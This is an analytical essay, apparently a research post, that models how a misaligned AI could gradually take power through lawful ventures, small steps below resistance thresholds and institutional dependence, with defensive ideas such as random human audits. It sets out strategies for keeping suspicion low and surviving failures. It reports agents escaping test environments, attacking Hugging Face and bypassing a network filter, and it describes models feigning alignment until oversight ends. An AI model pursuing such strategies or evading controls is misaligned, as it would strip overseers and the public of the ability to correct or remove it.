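First, a regulator uses an AI to draft its rules and letters. The AI could slip a convenient exemption into a definition, but lawyers, companies and the public read the drafts. Removing the AI would take some time and cause some annoyance, but the staff still know how to write rules, and the head of the regulator could cancel the contract in an afternoon. Courts are another check. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports warnings from former US officials that judges may overturn actions in which agencies used AI.

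Two years later, the AI also reads each application and recommends a decision, which a caseworker signs. Applicants get answers in days instead of months, so the regulator lets its staff shrink to 40. If it now removed the AI, those 40 people could decide 8,000 applications in the first year, leaving 52,000 unanswered. The head of the regulator could no longer reverse the change alone, because hiring and training 260 people would require money from the government. Companies waiting for licences would probably object.

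Old software is also slow and expensive for government agencies to replace. US Customs and Border Protection only recently retired a mainframe from the 1980s, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBP, Commerce Apply AI to Advance IT Modernization* (2026), and it had expected modernising some old components to take five to seven years. The acting technology chief at the Department of Commerce said that his department sometimes lacks the money or expertise to replace old systems, and that changing one affects every system connected to it.

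AI can also make replacement easier, though. ExecutiveGov reports that AI coding tools helped the border agency modernise old components about 40% faster than it had projected. The hypothetical regulator might be able to switch to another company's model much more cheaply than it could return to human caseworkers. It would still depend on AI, but a misaligned model would lose its influence unless its replacement shared its aims.

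In the third step, the regulator asks the AI to audit its decisions. This adds little to the cost of removal, but it affects whether anyone sees a reason to pay that cost. Let *q* be the probability, in the government's view, that the AI is steering decisions towards its own ends. Let *H* be the harm that removing it would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of removal. Removing the AI makes sense when

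*q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose *H* is $500 million. At the drafting stage, when removing the AI costs perhaps $5 million, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify it. Once the AI does the casework and removal costs $200 million, the government has to be more than 40% sure. After the AI takes over the audits as well, most of the evidence that could raise *q* above 40% comes from the AI itself.

At the casework stage, removing the AI therefore becomes too costly to justify on a vague suspicion. The government would need good evidence, which it loses at the audit stage. The regulator could protect itself by having people decide a random 5% of applications, which would give it something to compare the AI's decisions with. That would be 3,000 cases a year, or work for 15 caseworkers.

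Even after the third step, people outside the regulator could reverse the change. Parliament could pay for new staff, and a company that lost its licence could sue and demand reasons. Journalists could compare the regulator's figures with hospital records or insurance claims. These checks would be much weaker if the courts, the insurers and parliament's own researchers relied on the same model.

### When institutions need fewer people

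Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen across a whole society, even if no AI sought power. They distinguish two ways people keep large systems working in their interests. One is explicit control, such as voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is dependence, because economies and governments need human work and so have reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second form is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

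A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and interpret and apply the law. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. If AI produced most of the wealth and did most of the government's work, leaders would need fewer people's cooperation. Citizens could still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison probably understates the problem, since even an oil state needs human soldiers and clerks.

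About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, households would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to serve them unless governments redistributed the profits.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying for looser rules and making automation more popular, which would bring in more profit. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to influence both policy and public attitudes. Attempts to correct one system can also weaken people's influence over another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income,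 but citizens would then rely on the state for money while the state no longer needed their taxes.

This process would help an AI that was deliberately seeking power. In the hypothetical regulator, 260 people who might have refused a strange instruction or spoken to a journalist would have left before the AI attempted anything. However, the argument is theoretical, and reported AI use in government is still much too small to test it.

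### Would the people at the top lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, argues against Kulveit and colleagues that people would still own the companies, land and computers when wages disappeared. These owners would receive the income from capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. This would leave economic power with a small number of people, which is a serious problem but a different one from all of humanity losing control.

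The essay makes a similar point about politics, arguing that it is hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned (did what people intended). Only a few dozen people would have to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were heading for disaster. The essay's guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

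This seems a strong criticism of the original argument. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why ordinary citizens might lose influence, but say less about why presidents and chief executives would. The essay does present a version as more plausible, with about 20 leading AI companies and fierce competition between several blocs of countries. In that scenario, using somewhat misaligned AI brings such an advantage that people adopt beliefs to justify it and stop wanting to hear the truth.

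The objection is weaker if the AI is misaligned, as it is in gradual capture. In the essay, a president's main protection is an adviser that tells the truth, which a misaligned AI might not do. The essay also assumes that AI can invest capital owners' money well "absent sabotage from misaligned AI", but an owner whose accounts and forecasts all come from one system would find sabotage hard to recognise. Leaders would keep some advantages, such as human advisers and the legal power to dismiss a supplier, but they would need to suspect a problem before using them.

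The essay also argues that people could deal with gradual problems as they appear, when they would know much more than they do now. An AI takeover, by contrast, might not become apparent until it was too late, it says, and powerful AI systems would resist correction. Deliberate gradual capture has features of both. People would have years to respond, but the AI would be trying throughout to make the problem look smaller than it was.

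## Why the route can survive individual failures

An AI that gathered power over many years would have setbacks. Some of its companies would go bankrupt, and a minister who relied on its advice might lose an election. Gradual capture seems more able than a sudden strike to succeed despite setbacks, although how much more depends on whether they come one at a time or all together.

### All of the steps or only some of them

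Suppose that a sudden takeover has six steps. The AI has to copy itself to outside servers, stay hidden there, get into the power grid, get into military networks, shut both down on the same night and keep governments from restoring them. Say it has a 90% chance of completing each step once it has completed the earlier ones. The plan fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the six:

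0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 53%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that an AI could be good at every step and still fail almost half the time.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI pursuing gradual capture starts 50 ventures. Each has only a 30% chance of success, but the AI needs just 10 of them to work. If the ventures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

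C(50, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* ventures out of 50. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 50 gives about 96%. The AI would expect 15 successes on average, so it could do quite a lot worse than average and still have enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 30% chance that each venture succeeds. At 20%, the AI would get the 10 successes it needs about 56% of the time, and at 10%, only about 2.5% of the time. A sudden strike could also include backup methods. If each of its six steps had two independent methods, each 90% likely to work, the strike would succeed about 94% of the time. Backups are probably easier to arrange over ten years than over one night, but a slow plan does not automatically have them.

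Engineers use the same calculation for machines that keep running as long as enough of their parts work. *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a guide by Adams from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, lists the conditions for using it: the number of trials is fixed, each has the same chance of success, and none affects another. Adams adds that the method does not cover failures with a common cause.

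For an AI's ventures, the 96% depends on four conditions:

- The ventures succeed or fail independently.
- A failed venture loses only what the AI put into it. A limited company offers roughly this protection, since its creditors cannot usually claim the money of other companies.
- The AI keeps what it gains. This is doubtful today, because an owner can withdraw the profits or replace the model.
- No single failure ends the whole plan. An ordinary bankruptcy would not, but a fraud investigation that exposed the AI's aims might.

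The calculation also treats successes as interchangeable, but ten profitable shops would not give the AI control of a government. If the AI needed money, computing power, influence over regulators and some control over force, it would need enough successes of each kind. If it had a 96% chance of getting enough of each kind, and those chances were independent, its chance of getting enough of all four would be about 85%. Nobody knows how many successes of any kind would be enough, so the threshold of 10 is as much a guess as the 30%.

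### Running out of money

All 50 ventures start with their funding in place. An AI that paid for later ventures out of the profits of earlier ones might never reach the fiftieth, because a run of early losses could leave it with nothing to reinvest, which probability theorists call ruin.

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, describes the standard case. A gambler starts with *i* dollars and bets one dollar at a time, winning each bet with probability *p* and losing it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. Play stops when the gambler reaches a target of *N* dollars or has nothing left. The chance of reaching the target is

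(1 − (*q*/*p*)ⁱ) / (1 − (*q*/*p*)ᴺ),

or simply *i*/*N* if the odds are even.

An imaginary company has $5 million and wants to reach $20 million. Each of its projects gains or loses $1 million. The table shows how its prospects change with the odds and the size of its bets.

| Starting money | Size of each project | Chance that a project succeeds | Chance of reaching $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
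| $5 million | $1 million | 55% | 65% |
| $5 million | $1 million | 50% | 25% |
| $5 million | $1 million | 45% | 3% |
| $1 million | $1 million | 55% | 19% |
| $5 million | $5 million | 55% | 33% |

A small edge matters a great deal when a company repeats the same kind of bet many times. Even with that edge, the company can fail while it is poor or if it stakes everything on one project. An AI would therefore be most likely to fail early, when it had little money and one bad year could bankrupt it.

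Gains and losses from real ventures are rarely equal. If 30% of ventures succeed and the rest lose everything, each success has to pay back about 3.3 times its cost for the AI to break even. High returns could make up for many failures, as they do for start-up investors, but the AI would need enough money to keep going until a venture succeeded.

### Failures with a shared cause

Independence is the least plausible of the four conditions. Many ventures can fail together because they share a cause, such as the same model or strategy, which is called correlated failure. Customers in Anthropic's Project Vend talked Claude into giving discounts, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on copies running other shops. A new law on automated companies could also hurt all of them at once.

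Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from the same village, whose answers tend to be alike. They use a formula that also gives a rough idea of the effect here. If every pair among *n* ventures has correlation *ρ*, the ventures carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that one venture's result gives no hint of another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all succeed or fail together.

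With 50 ventures and an assumed correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives 50 / 5.9, or between 8 and 9 independent ventures. Needing 10 successes out of 50 is then roughly like needing two out of eight, which has about a 74% chance instead of 96%. Starting more ventures would hardly help. A thousand would be equivalent to just under 10 independent ones, and at this correlation no number of ventures could be equivalent to more than 10.

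The 74% is approximate, partly because of rounding. Two out of eight is a slightly harder target than 10 out of 50, and with nine ventures instead of eight the answer would be 80%. The formula also describes only how much the average result varies, and the same correlation can arise in different ways. If good and bad conditions shift all the ventures' chances smoothly around 30%, a fuller calculation (using a beta-binomial distribution) gives about 73%. Suppose instead there is a 19% chance that one hidden flaw destroys all 50 ventures, and that otherwise each independently has a 37% chance of success. The average and the correlation are the same, but the AI gets its 10 successes about 81% of the time, and when it falls short, it has almost always lost every venture.

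Correlation can help a plan that is unlikely to work. If the AI needed 20 successes out of 50, it would get them about 8% of the time with independent ventures and about 27% of the time in the correlated, beta-binomial version, because correlation makes both very good and very bad results more common. So correlation weakens gradual capture only when the AI would otherwise expect to succeed comfortably.

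### How alike AI systems are

The best evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes comes from tests with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

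Kim and colleagues then simulated up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewing the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not account for the whole gap. Still, applying to 20 firms gave rejected applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

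Forecasts from rival companies' models look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. It suggests overlapping training data and similar designs and human-feedback training as possible causes. But part of this correlation would appear even among forecasters with nothing in common, because an unexpected event surprises everyone. For example, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

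No single number can measure how alike models are. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and which models and questions they include. None of these studies measured whether AI-run companies fail together. The losses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench may reflect a shared weakness at finding customers, but eight new businesses are too few to tell. The 0.1 in the calculation is therefore an assumption, and the real figure for copies of one model could well be higher.

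Copies of a single model can share the same weaknesses. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that programmers who get similar code from the same AI tools may build similar vulnerabilities into the software of several large companies. If an AI wrote the software for all its ventures, a hacker who found one flaw might be able to rob them all. Copies would also be poor auditors of each other. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

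An AI could try to spread its risks by entering unrelated industries, working in several countries, letting human managers make some decisions or hiring other companies' models. Each option has a drawback. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared method can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave the group worse off through correlated failures. An AI would face the same problem across its own ventures, since it might be the best available manager for each of them but could repeat the same mistakes in all of them. A rival model or a human manager would make different mistakes but might also have different goals, so the AI would have to give up some control to withstand individual failures better.

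### Barnett's argument from the risk of failure

Even with these weaknesses, a slow and lawful plan avoids dangers that an open attempt at takeover cannot. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, made this argument in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). Someone might expose a violent plan too early, or catch the AI recruiting other AIs or humans. The AI might also lose the fight, since everyone whose goals it threatened, including other misaligned AIs, would have a reason to resist. Its opponents could then shut it down. An AI that sold its services lawfully would take none of these risks and could still become rich enough to buy much of what it wanted.

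With *p* again standing for the chance that an open attempt succeeds, let *V* be what success would be worth to the AI after the costs of fighting, and *L* what it could get by lawful means. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, violence makes sense only when

*p* × *V* > *L*.

Hypothetically, if lawful business would give the AI 60% of what control would, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. In this sense, the AI would give up little by accumulating lawfully. But if business would give it only 1% of what control would, a 2% chance of success would justify an attempt.

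Barnett therefore also assumes that the AI is somewhat risk-averse. Suppose the AI values resources by their square root, so that 100 times as much is worth only 10 times as much to it. If it could lawfully get 1% of the world's resources, it would try to take everything only if its chance of success were above 10%. An AI that valued every additional unit equally would try at any chance above 1%, and nobody knows which kind of goals training would produce.

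Barnett expects AIs to live within a system of law and trade, and he does not use this argument to warn about gradual capture. He thinks a peaceful takeover, in which AIs lawfully earn almost all the wealth, would not be very bad in itself. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same discussion that AIs could use legitimate means to reduce human rights and then the human population, until a few people lived in something like a nature reserve. Either way, the risks Barnett describes would give a power-seeking AI a reason to choose companies and lobbyists over an attack, because it might gain control later and would keep its lawful income if it didn't.

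### When failure stops being likely

Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for AI risk assume AIs that could take over very easily, with near certainty and by many different methods. Even a strong dislike of failed takeovers would barely affect such an AI's decision. If success is much less certain, Carlsmith argues, the decision also depends on how bad the AI would consider failure and how much it would gain from control compared with its best peaceful alternative.

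This reply limits Barnett's argument without refuting it. As *p* approaches 1, the risk of failure drops out of the inequality, and the AI compares only *V* and *L*, which might still be close. An AI that could easily defeat humans would have little to fear from them, so it might gain little by fighting. But humans could keep building rival AIs, and they would still own land, energy and other things the AI might want.

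*L* could also fall. *AGI and war* responds to Garett Jones's suggestion that superintelligent AI would trade with weaker humans, just as powerful people trade with powerless ones today. It argues that trade is now better than conquest because human work produces most of what is valuable, so killing people destroys most of what a conqueror would want. That reason would disappear if AI could do the work itself. An AI might still earn lawful income by trading with other AIs, but it would lose less by turning on its human customers.

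Compromise can fail for other reasons too. *Will AI and humanity go to war* applies a standard model in which two sides fight when they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. It argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure. An AI that expected to be much stronger in five years would struggle to convince anyone that it would still honour today's agreement.

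Gradual capture would change these calculations. An AI with few resources would probably lose an open fight, so it would have good reason to accumulate resources quietly and accept some failures. Each success would then bring it more computing power and more people who depended on it, which would raise *p*. If *p* rose far enough, the AI might stop accumulating and strike. The argument from failure tolerance therefore applies best to AIs that can run many ventures at once but would still probably lose a fight.

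## Why small steps may not cause alarm

An AI that loses a company to bankruptcy can start another, as long as people treat the bankruptcy as an ordinary one. They might, because people often accept a small loss when fighting it would take more time and money than the loss is worth. An actor who understands this can try to keep every step too small to be worth resisting.

### The threshold argument

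In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents forbid him to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which leaves no more of him under water than before. He starts to wade, goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls this "salami tactics", because the actor takes the whole sausage one slice at a time.

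Schelling thought most commitments have a threshold below which nobody enforces them, and that the threshold itself is usually unclear. A country is unlikely to start a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can therefore try a small intrusion and call it an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, the intrusion sets a precedent and the next one can be larger.

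*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without provoking a major war, gives a formal model of the defender's choice. The defender accepts a step when resisting would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. In a simplified version, let *S* be the loss from the step itself, *F* the further losses the defender expects if it lets the step pass, *r* the chance that resisting works and *C* the cost of resisting. Resistance makes sense when

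*r* × (*S* + *F*) > *C*.

Suppose an AI plans 100 steps that each cost the public $2 million, perhaps by weakening a licensing rule or making one more hospital dependent on its software. The government could be certain of blocking any one step, but doing so would cost $10 million in legal fees and lost services. If it looks at each step on its own, it will do nothing, because blocking the step costs more than allowing it, and the public will lose $200 million in total.

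The government would choose differently if it suspected a plan. Suppose that resisting the first step would end the whole series, and let *b* be the probability the government assigns to there being a series. The expected saving from resisting, in millions of dollars, is then 2 + 198 × *b*, which exceeds the $10 million cost of resisting once *b* is above about 4%. So the AI has to keep suspicion low as well as take small steps. If the last step would give the AI lasting control over people, the loss would be far greater than $200 million, and a much weaker suspicion would justify resisting.

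A government can't act on every weak suspicion. If 10,000 ordinary companies took similar steps each year, blocking them all at $10 million each would cost $100 billion. The AI's best protection may be that so many harmless steps look just like its own. The AI would also benefit if blocking one step did not end the series, because the government would then spend $10 million to avoid a $2 million loss and face another attempt the next month.

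Salami tactics can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba, and that the Korean War might have begun as an incident meant to stay below the American threshold. He suggested that a defender who cannot draw an exact line might do well to react strongly to an occasional minor trespass, so that nobody can be sure which steps are safe. A regulator could do something similar by investigating a few small breaches far more thoroughly than they seem to deserve.

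### Hungary, 1945–49

The term goes back at least to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who claimed to have defeated his rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami". According to Time's *Hungary*, his party won 17% of the vote in the free elections of 1945, and the democratic Smallholders Party won 56.5%. By Rákosi's own account, which *Hungary* summarises, he then joined a coalition and worked to keep the other parties divided.

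Members of the old regime lost their positions first, in 1945, and few democrats wanted to defend them. Country Studies, a reference series, describes the next steps. The coalition's Smallholder and Social Democratic members began to lose power in 1946. In 1947, the Soviet Union ordered the arrest of Béla Kovács, the Smallholders' secretary general, on a false charge of plotting against the government, and the Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned. The Communists forced the Social Democrats to merge with them in 1948. In the 1949 election, voters could choose only a single list of candidates.

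Rákosi wrote that his party discussed its final aim, the dictatorship of the proletariat, only before limited audiences, because open discussion would have caused "great alarm" among its partners. In the model's terms, he was keeping *F* low. But according to *Time*, he insisted on complete control of the Interior Ministry and the secret police from the start.

Hungary is weaker evidence for the threshold argument than its fame suggests. Arresting Kovács, a party's secretary general, was not a small step, and Nagy formally demanded his return. Hungarians could see much of what was happening, but a Soviet army occupied the country, so *C* was very high. Rákosi probably also exaggerated his own foresight, since Communists took power in similar ways elsewhere in Soviet-occupied Eastern Europe. An AI that started with a few companies would have no army behind it, so it would depend much more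 on people seeing nothing to resist.

### Lawful steps with ordinary explanations

States that use salami tactics usually need a cover story. *Salami Tactics* recounts that when the United States took Florida from Spain piece by piece in the 1810s, President James Madison publicly blamed private rebels whom his own agents had encouraged. Spain had reason to disbelieve him, because the two countries were already rivals and he had been open about wanting Florida.

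An AI that accumulated power through business might not need to lie about its purchases. If a logistics company run by an AI bought a data centre, an investigator who asked why could be told, truthfully, that the directors expected to make a profit. The AI might have a further reason for recommending the purchase, but the transaction would not reveal it.

The seller and the planning authority would also have agreed to the sale. Salami tactics between states, by contrast, involve changes that the other side never accepted and can protest. A lawful purchase breaks no rule, so an official who wanted to stop it would have to explain why this company should not do what its competitors do.

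Many bystanders would benefit too. Patients might get cheaper care from a hospital that used the AI's software, and companies would get their licences sooner. The people best placed to object would often be the AI's customers, who would lose something if the objection succeeded. The harm might also be spread too thinly for anyone to fight, as when a million people share a loss of $2 million and each loses $2.

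In *What failure looks like*, Christiano writes that under unplanned drift, the forces taking control from humans would look much like corporate lobbying in the short term. People could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

Small steps can still cause alarm. According to *Salami Tactics*, the more frequent and brazen they are, the more likely the defender is to conclude that the other side has unlimited ambitions. A company that bought one data centre would attract little attention, but one that bought 40 in a year would probably interest competition authorities, journalists and rivals, even if every purchase was legal.

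### Missing warning shots

Good safety work could make the problem harder to see. As Christiano points out, people who are good at stopping small failures early may never experience the medium-sized failure that would prompt a strong response.

A bank might stop a fraudulent transfer, a developer might retrain a model that lied to customers, and a ministry might cancel a contract after some odd decisions. Each response would be sensible and would give the public little reason to worry. But clumsy systems would be the most likely to get caught. Christiano warns that if people give more influence to systems that seem well behaved, seeming well behaved becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence. The next failure might then come from a system that people could no longer remove.

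This is no reason to let medium-sized failures happen, since they could hurt people and might escalate. A society also doesn't have to wait for such a failure before it acts. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that airlines can learn from them before an accident occurs. Similarly, a government might act on a record of 500 minor frauds by copies of the same model, even if there had been no disaster. But companies would have to report failures that they would rather fix quietly, and someone would have to notice what the failures had in common.

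### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses

A sizeable warning shot did occur in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

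METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that they seemed to want to understand how the test's scoring program worked more than to steal the answers. The agents did not copy their weights to outside servers or try to obtain other computers to run on. Nobody has shown that they were seeking a takeover, so the case is evidence only about how humans respond to an obvious attack.

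The companies responded within weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on its latest models, which it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

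These pauses presumably hurt the companies a good deal, since they were competing to release better models. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack.

A smaller incident then seems to have led to a broader pause. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation involving tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), instead linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer.

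If the first account is right, it fits the model well. Asking a chatbot some questions does very little harm, so *S* was tiny. But after July, OpenAI had good reason to worry about what such an agent might do next, which raised *F*. An AI that planned to keep its steps below the threshold could not count on the threshold staying the same, because another company's careless agent might suddenly lower it.

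AI-run businesses have met a much milder reaction. Anthropic expanded Project Vend despite Claude's blunders, which included selling metal cubes at a loss, and nobody paused a model's training in response.

The threshold argument predicts this contrast, but it would probably have appeared anyway. These businesses are small and their owners can close them, so people have little reason to be alarmed. A proper test of the argument would examine how people reacted to a lawful AI business that really was dangerous, and there is no known case.

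### Would people resist anyway?

The threshold argument assumes that defenders weigh benefits against drawbacks one step at a time. Jedlička gives reasons to doubt this in his August 2026 critique of gradual scenarios. He argues that people respond to what they think an event means, and that their response can be out of proportion to the event. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, a minor decision by an AI might set off large protests if people already saw AI as a threat.

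He criticises two accounts of slow catastrophe, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that increases the danger. Workers who lose their jobs may lose political influence, but they may also organise, strike and vote for restrictions. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and more recently unions in creative industries have demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups.

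Jedlička thinks AI companies' employees, suppliers and other dependants might form a bloc to defend the technology, and could come into serious conflict with the people resisting it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops, which he calls a "social singularity".

He criticises scenarios of drift, but much of his criticism also applies to deliberate capture. Opponents of automation could obstruct a misaligned AI without suspecting that it had a plan. If a union won a rule that people must decide licence applications, a regulator would keep its caseworkers, whatever the union thought about AI takeover. To succeed, the AI would have to avoid threatening jobs, profits and habits that people defend for their own reasons, which is harder than hiding its aims.

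### The banks' restrictions

Large US banks resisted in this way in October 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that they were finding outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, which breaks most banks' rules. Morgan Stanley began blocking the agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi also restricted them.

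Most of this activity appears to have been lawful. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* notes that a transaction may count as authorised if the customer shared the password. Some agents reportedly called customer service centres or went beyond their instructions, but Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports that customers had lost money as a result.

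The banks therefore acted before suffering a clear loss, which counts against the idea that lawful activity goes unopposed until it does visible harm. They worried about future transfers and who would pay for mistakes. They also had a commercial reason to act. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that agents could move customers' idle deposits to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest. A bank might be much less careful with an AI that brought deposits in.

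The brokerage Charles Schwab probably lost little business by blocking AI agents. Its chief executive said it was blocking attempts by major agents only in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, so few customers would have noticed. If millions of people relied on agents to pay their bills, a bank that blocked them could lose customers to one that allowed them.

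Banks' restrictions on AI agents are already partial. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* explains that Citi lets approved providers read account data but not move money. Schwab is developing a similar connection. Mills reports that executives expect customers to want agents and are looking for a compromise. Banks also struggle to tell whether a customer or an agent is using a login, so some agents may get past the restrictions.

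An AI could work around the restrictions by having a person make the payments. If it advised a company's treasurer, who logged in and approved each transfer herself, the bank would see a customer following its rules. The restrictions would still have some effect, because the treasurer could refuse to make a transfer that an AI with its own login could make without her.

Wider opposition might arrive too late. Jedlička concedes that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that suppressed it might entrench the existing order. By then, removing the AI could be much harder, as it was for the hypothetical licensing regulator once most of its caseworkers had gone. A protest movement that formed that late would need much more support than an earlier one to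 get the same result.

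## Why slowness is costly

Small steps may avoid alarm, but they take time, and an AI has to last long enough to finish them. Even if no government objects, the AI's own developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model. A longer plan gives the developer more chances to do this.

### How long accumulation would take

Let *A* be the wealth an AI controls, growing at a yearly rate *a*, and let *R* be everyone else's wealth, growing at a rate *b*. The ratio *A*/*R* then grows at the rate *a* − *b*, which is the growth gap, *g*. If the AI's share of all wealth is *s*, the ratio equals *s*/(1 − *s*), and its natural logarithm rises by *g* each year. Getting from a share of *s*₀ to a share of *s*₁ therefore takes

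(ln(*s*₁/(1 − *s*₁)) − ln(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀))) / *g*

years. For a share of one millionth the logarithm is about −13.8, and for 10% it is about −2.2, a difference of 11.6. With a gap of 20 percentage points a year, or 0.2, the journey takes about 58 years. With a gap of 100 points it takes about 12.

McKinsey's *Household wealth watch* puts the net worth of all households at $570 trillion in 2025, so an AI starting with one millionth of the world's wealth would have about $570 million. Household wealth grew by 7.3% in 2025 and has grown by an average of 5.9% a year since 2000, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. The rates in the formula compound continuously, so to stay 20 points ahead of 5.9% growth, the AI would have to increase its wealth by about 29% every year. To stay 100 points ahead, it would have to nearly triple its wealth every year.

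| Growth gap (illustrative) | From one millionth to 0.1% | To 10% | To 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 years | 232 years | 276 years |
| 20 points | 35 years | 58 years | 69 years |
| 50 points | 14 years | 23 years | 28 years |
| 100 points | 7 years | 12 years | 14 years |

The real gap would depend largely on the AI's competitors. With a gap of 20 points, starting with ten times as much money, $5.7 billion instead of $570 million, saves only 11.5 years. An AI that started with $15,000, roughly GPT-6 Astra's final balance in the vending simulation, would need 111 years to reach 10% with the same gap, or 22 years with a gap of 100 points.

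The 10% target is arbitrary. An AI that had captured a few regulators might need much less, and one that invested other people's savings might direct far more money than it earned. But with compounding, most of the gains come near the end, whatever the target. With a gap of 100 points, an AI halfway through its 12 years would hold only about 0.04% of the world's wealth.

### The case for patience

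In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a very advanced AI might not mind waiting decades, since it could be functionally immortal. He imagines it using that time to build trust and dependence, much as Christiano's influence-seekers do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that a weaker AI might make a deal with people, but would probably keep it only until it had the capabilities for a takeover.

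An AI that does not age can still come to an end, though. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next year is the same however old it is, yet it eventually decays. Whether an AI benefits from patience depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that something ends a plan that has survived so far. Waiting is worthwhile if that rate is very low.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) states a similar condition. A misaligned model has reason to act aligned during training only if it expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because the model finds a way to end it. The expectation does not have to be correct, so a model could wait for an opportunity that never came or act on one that did not exist.

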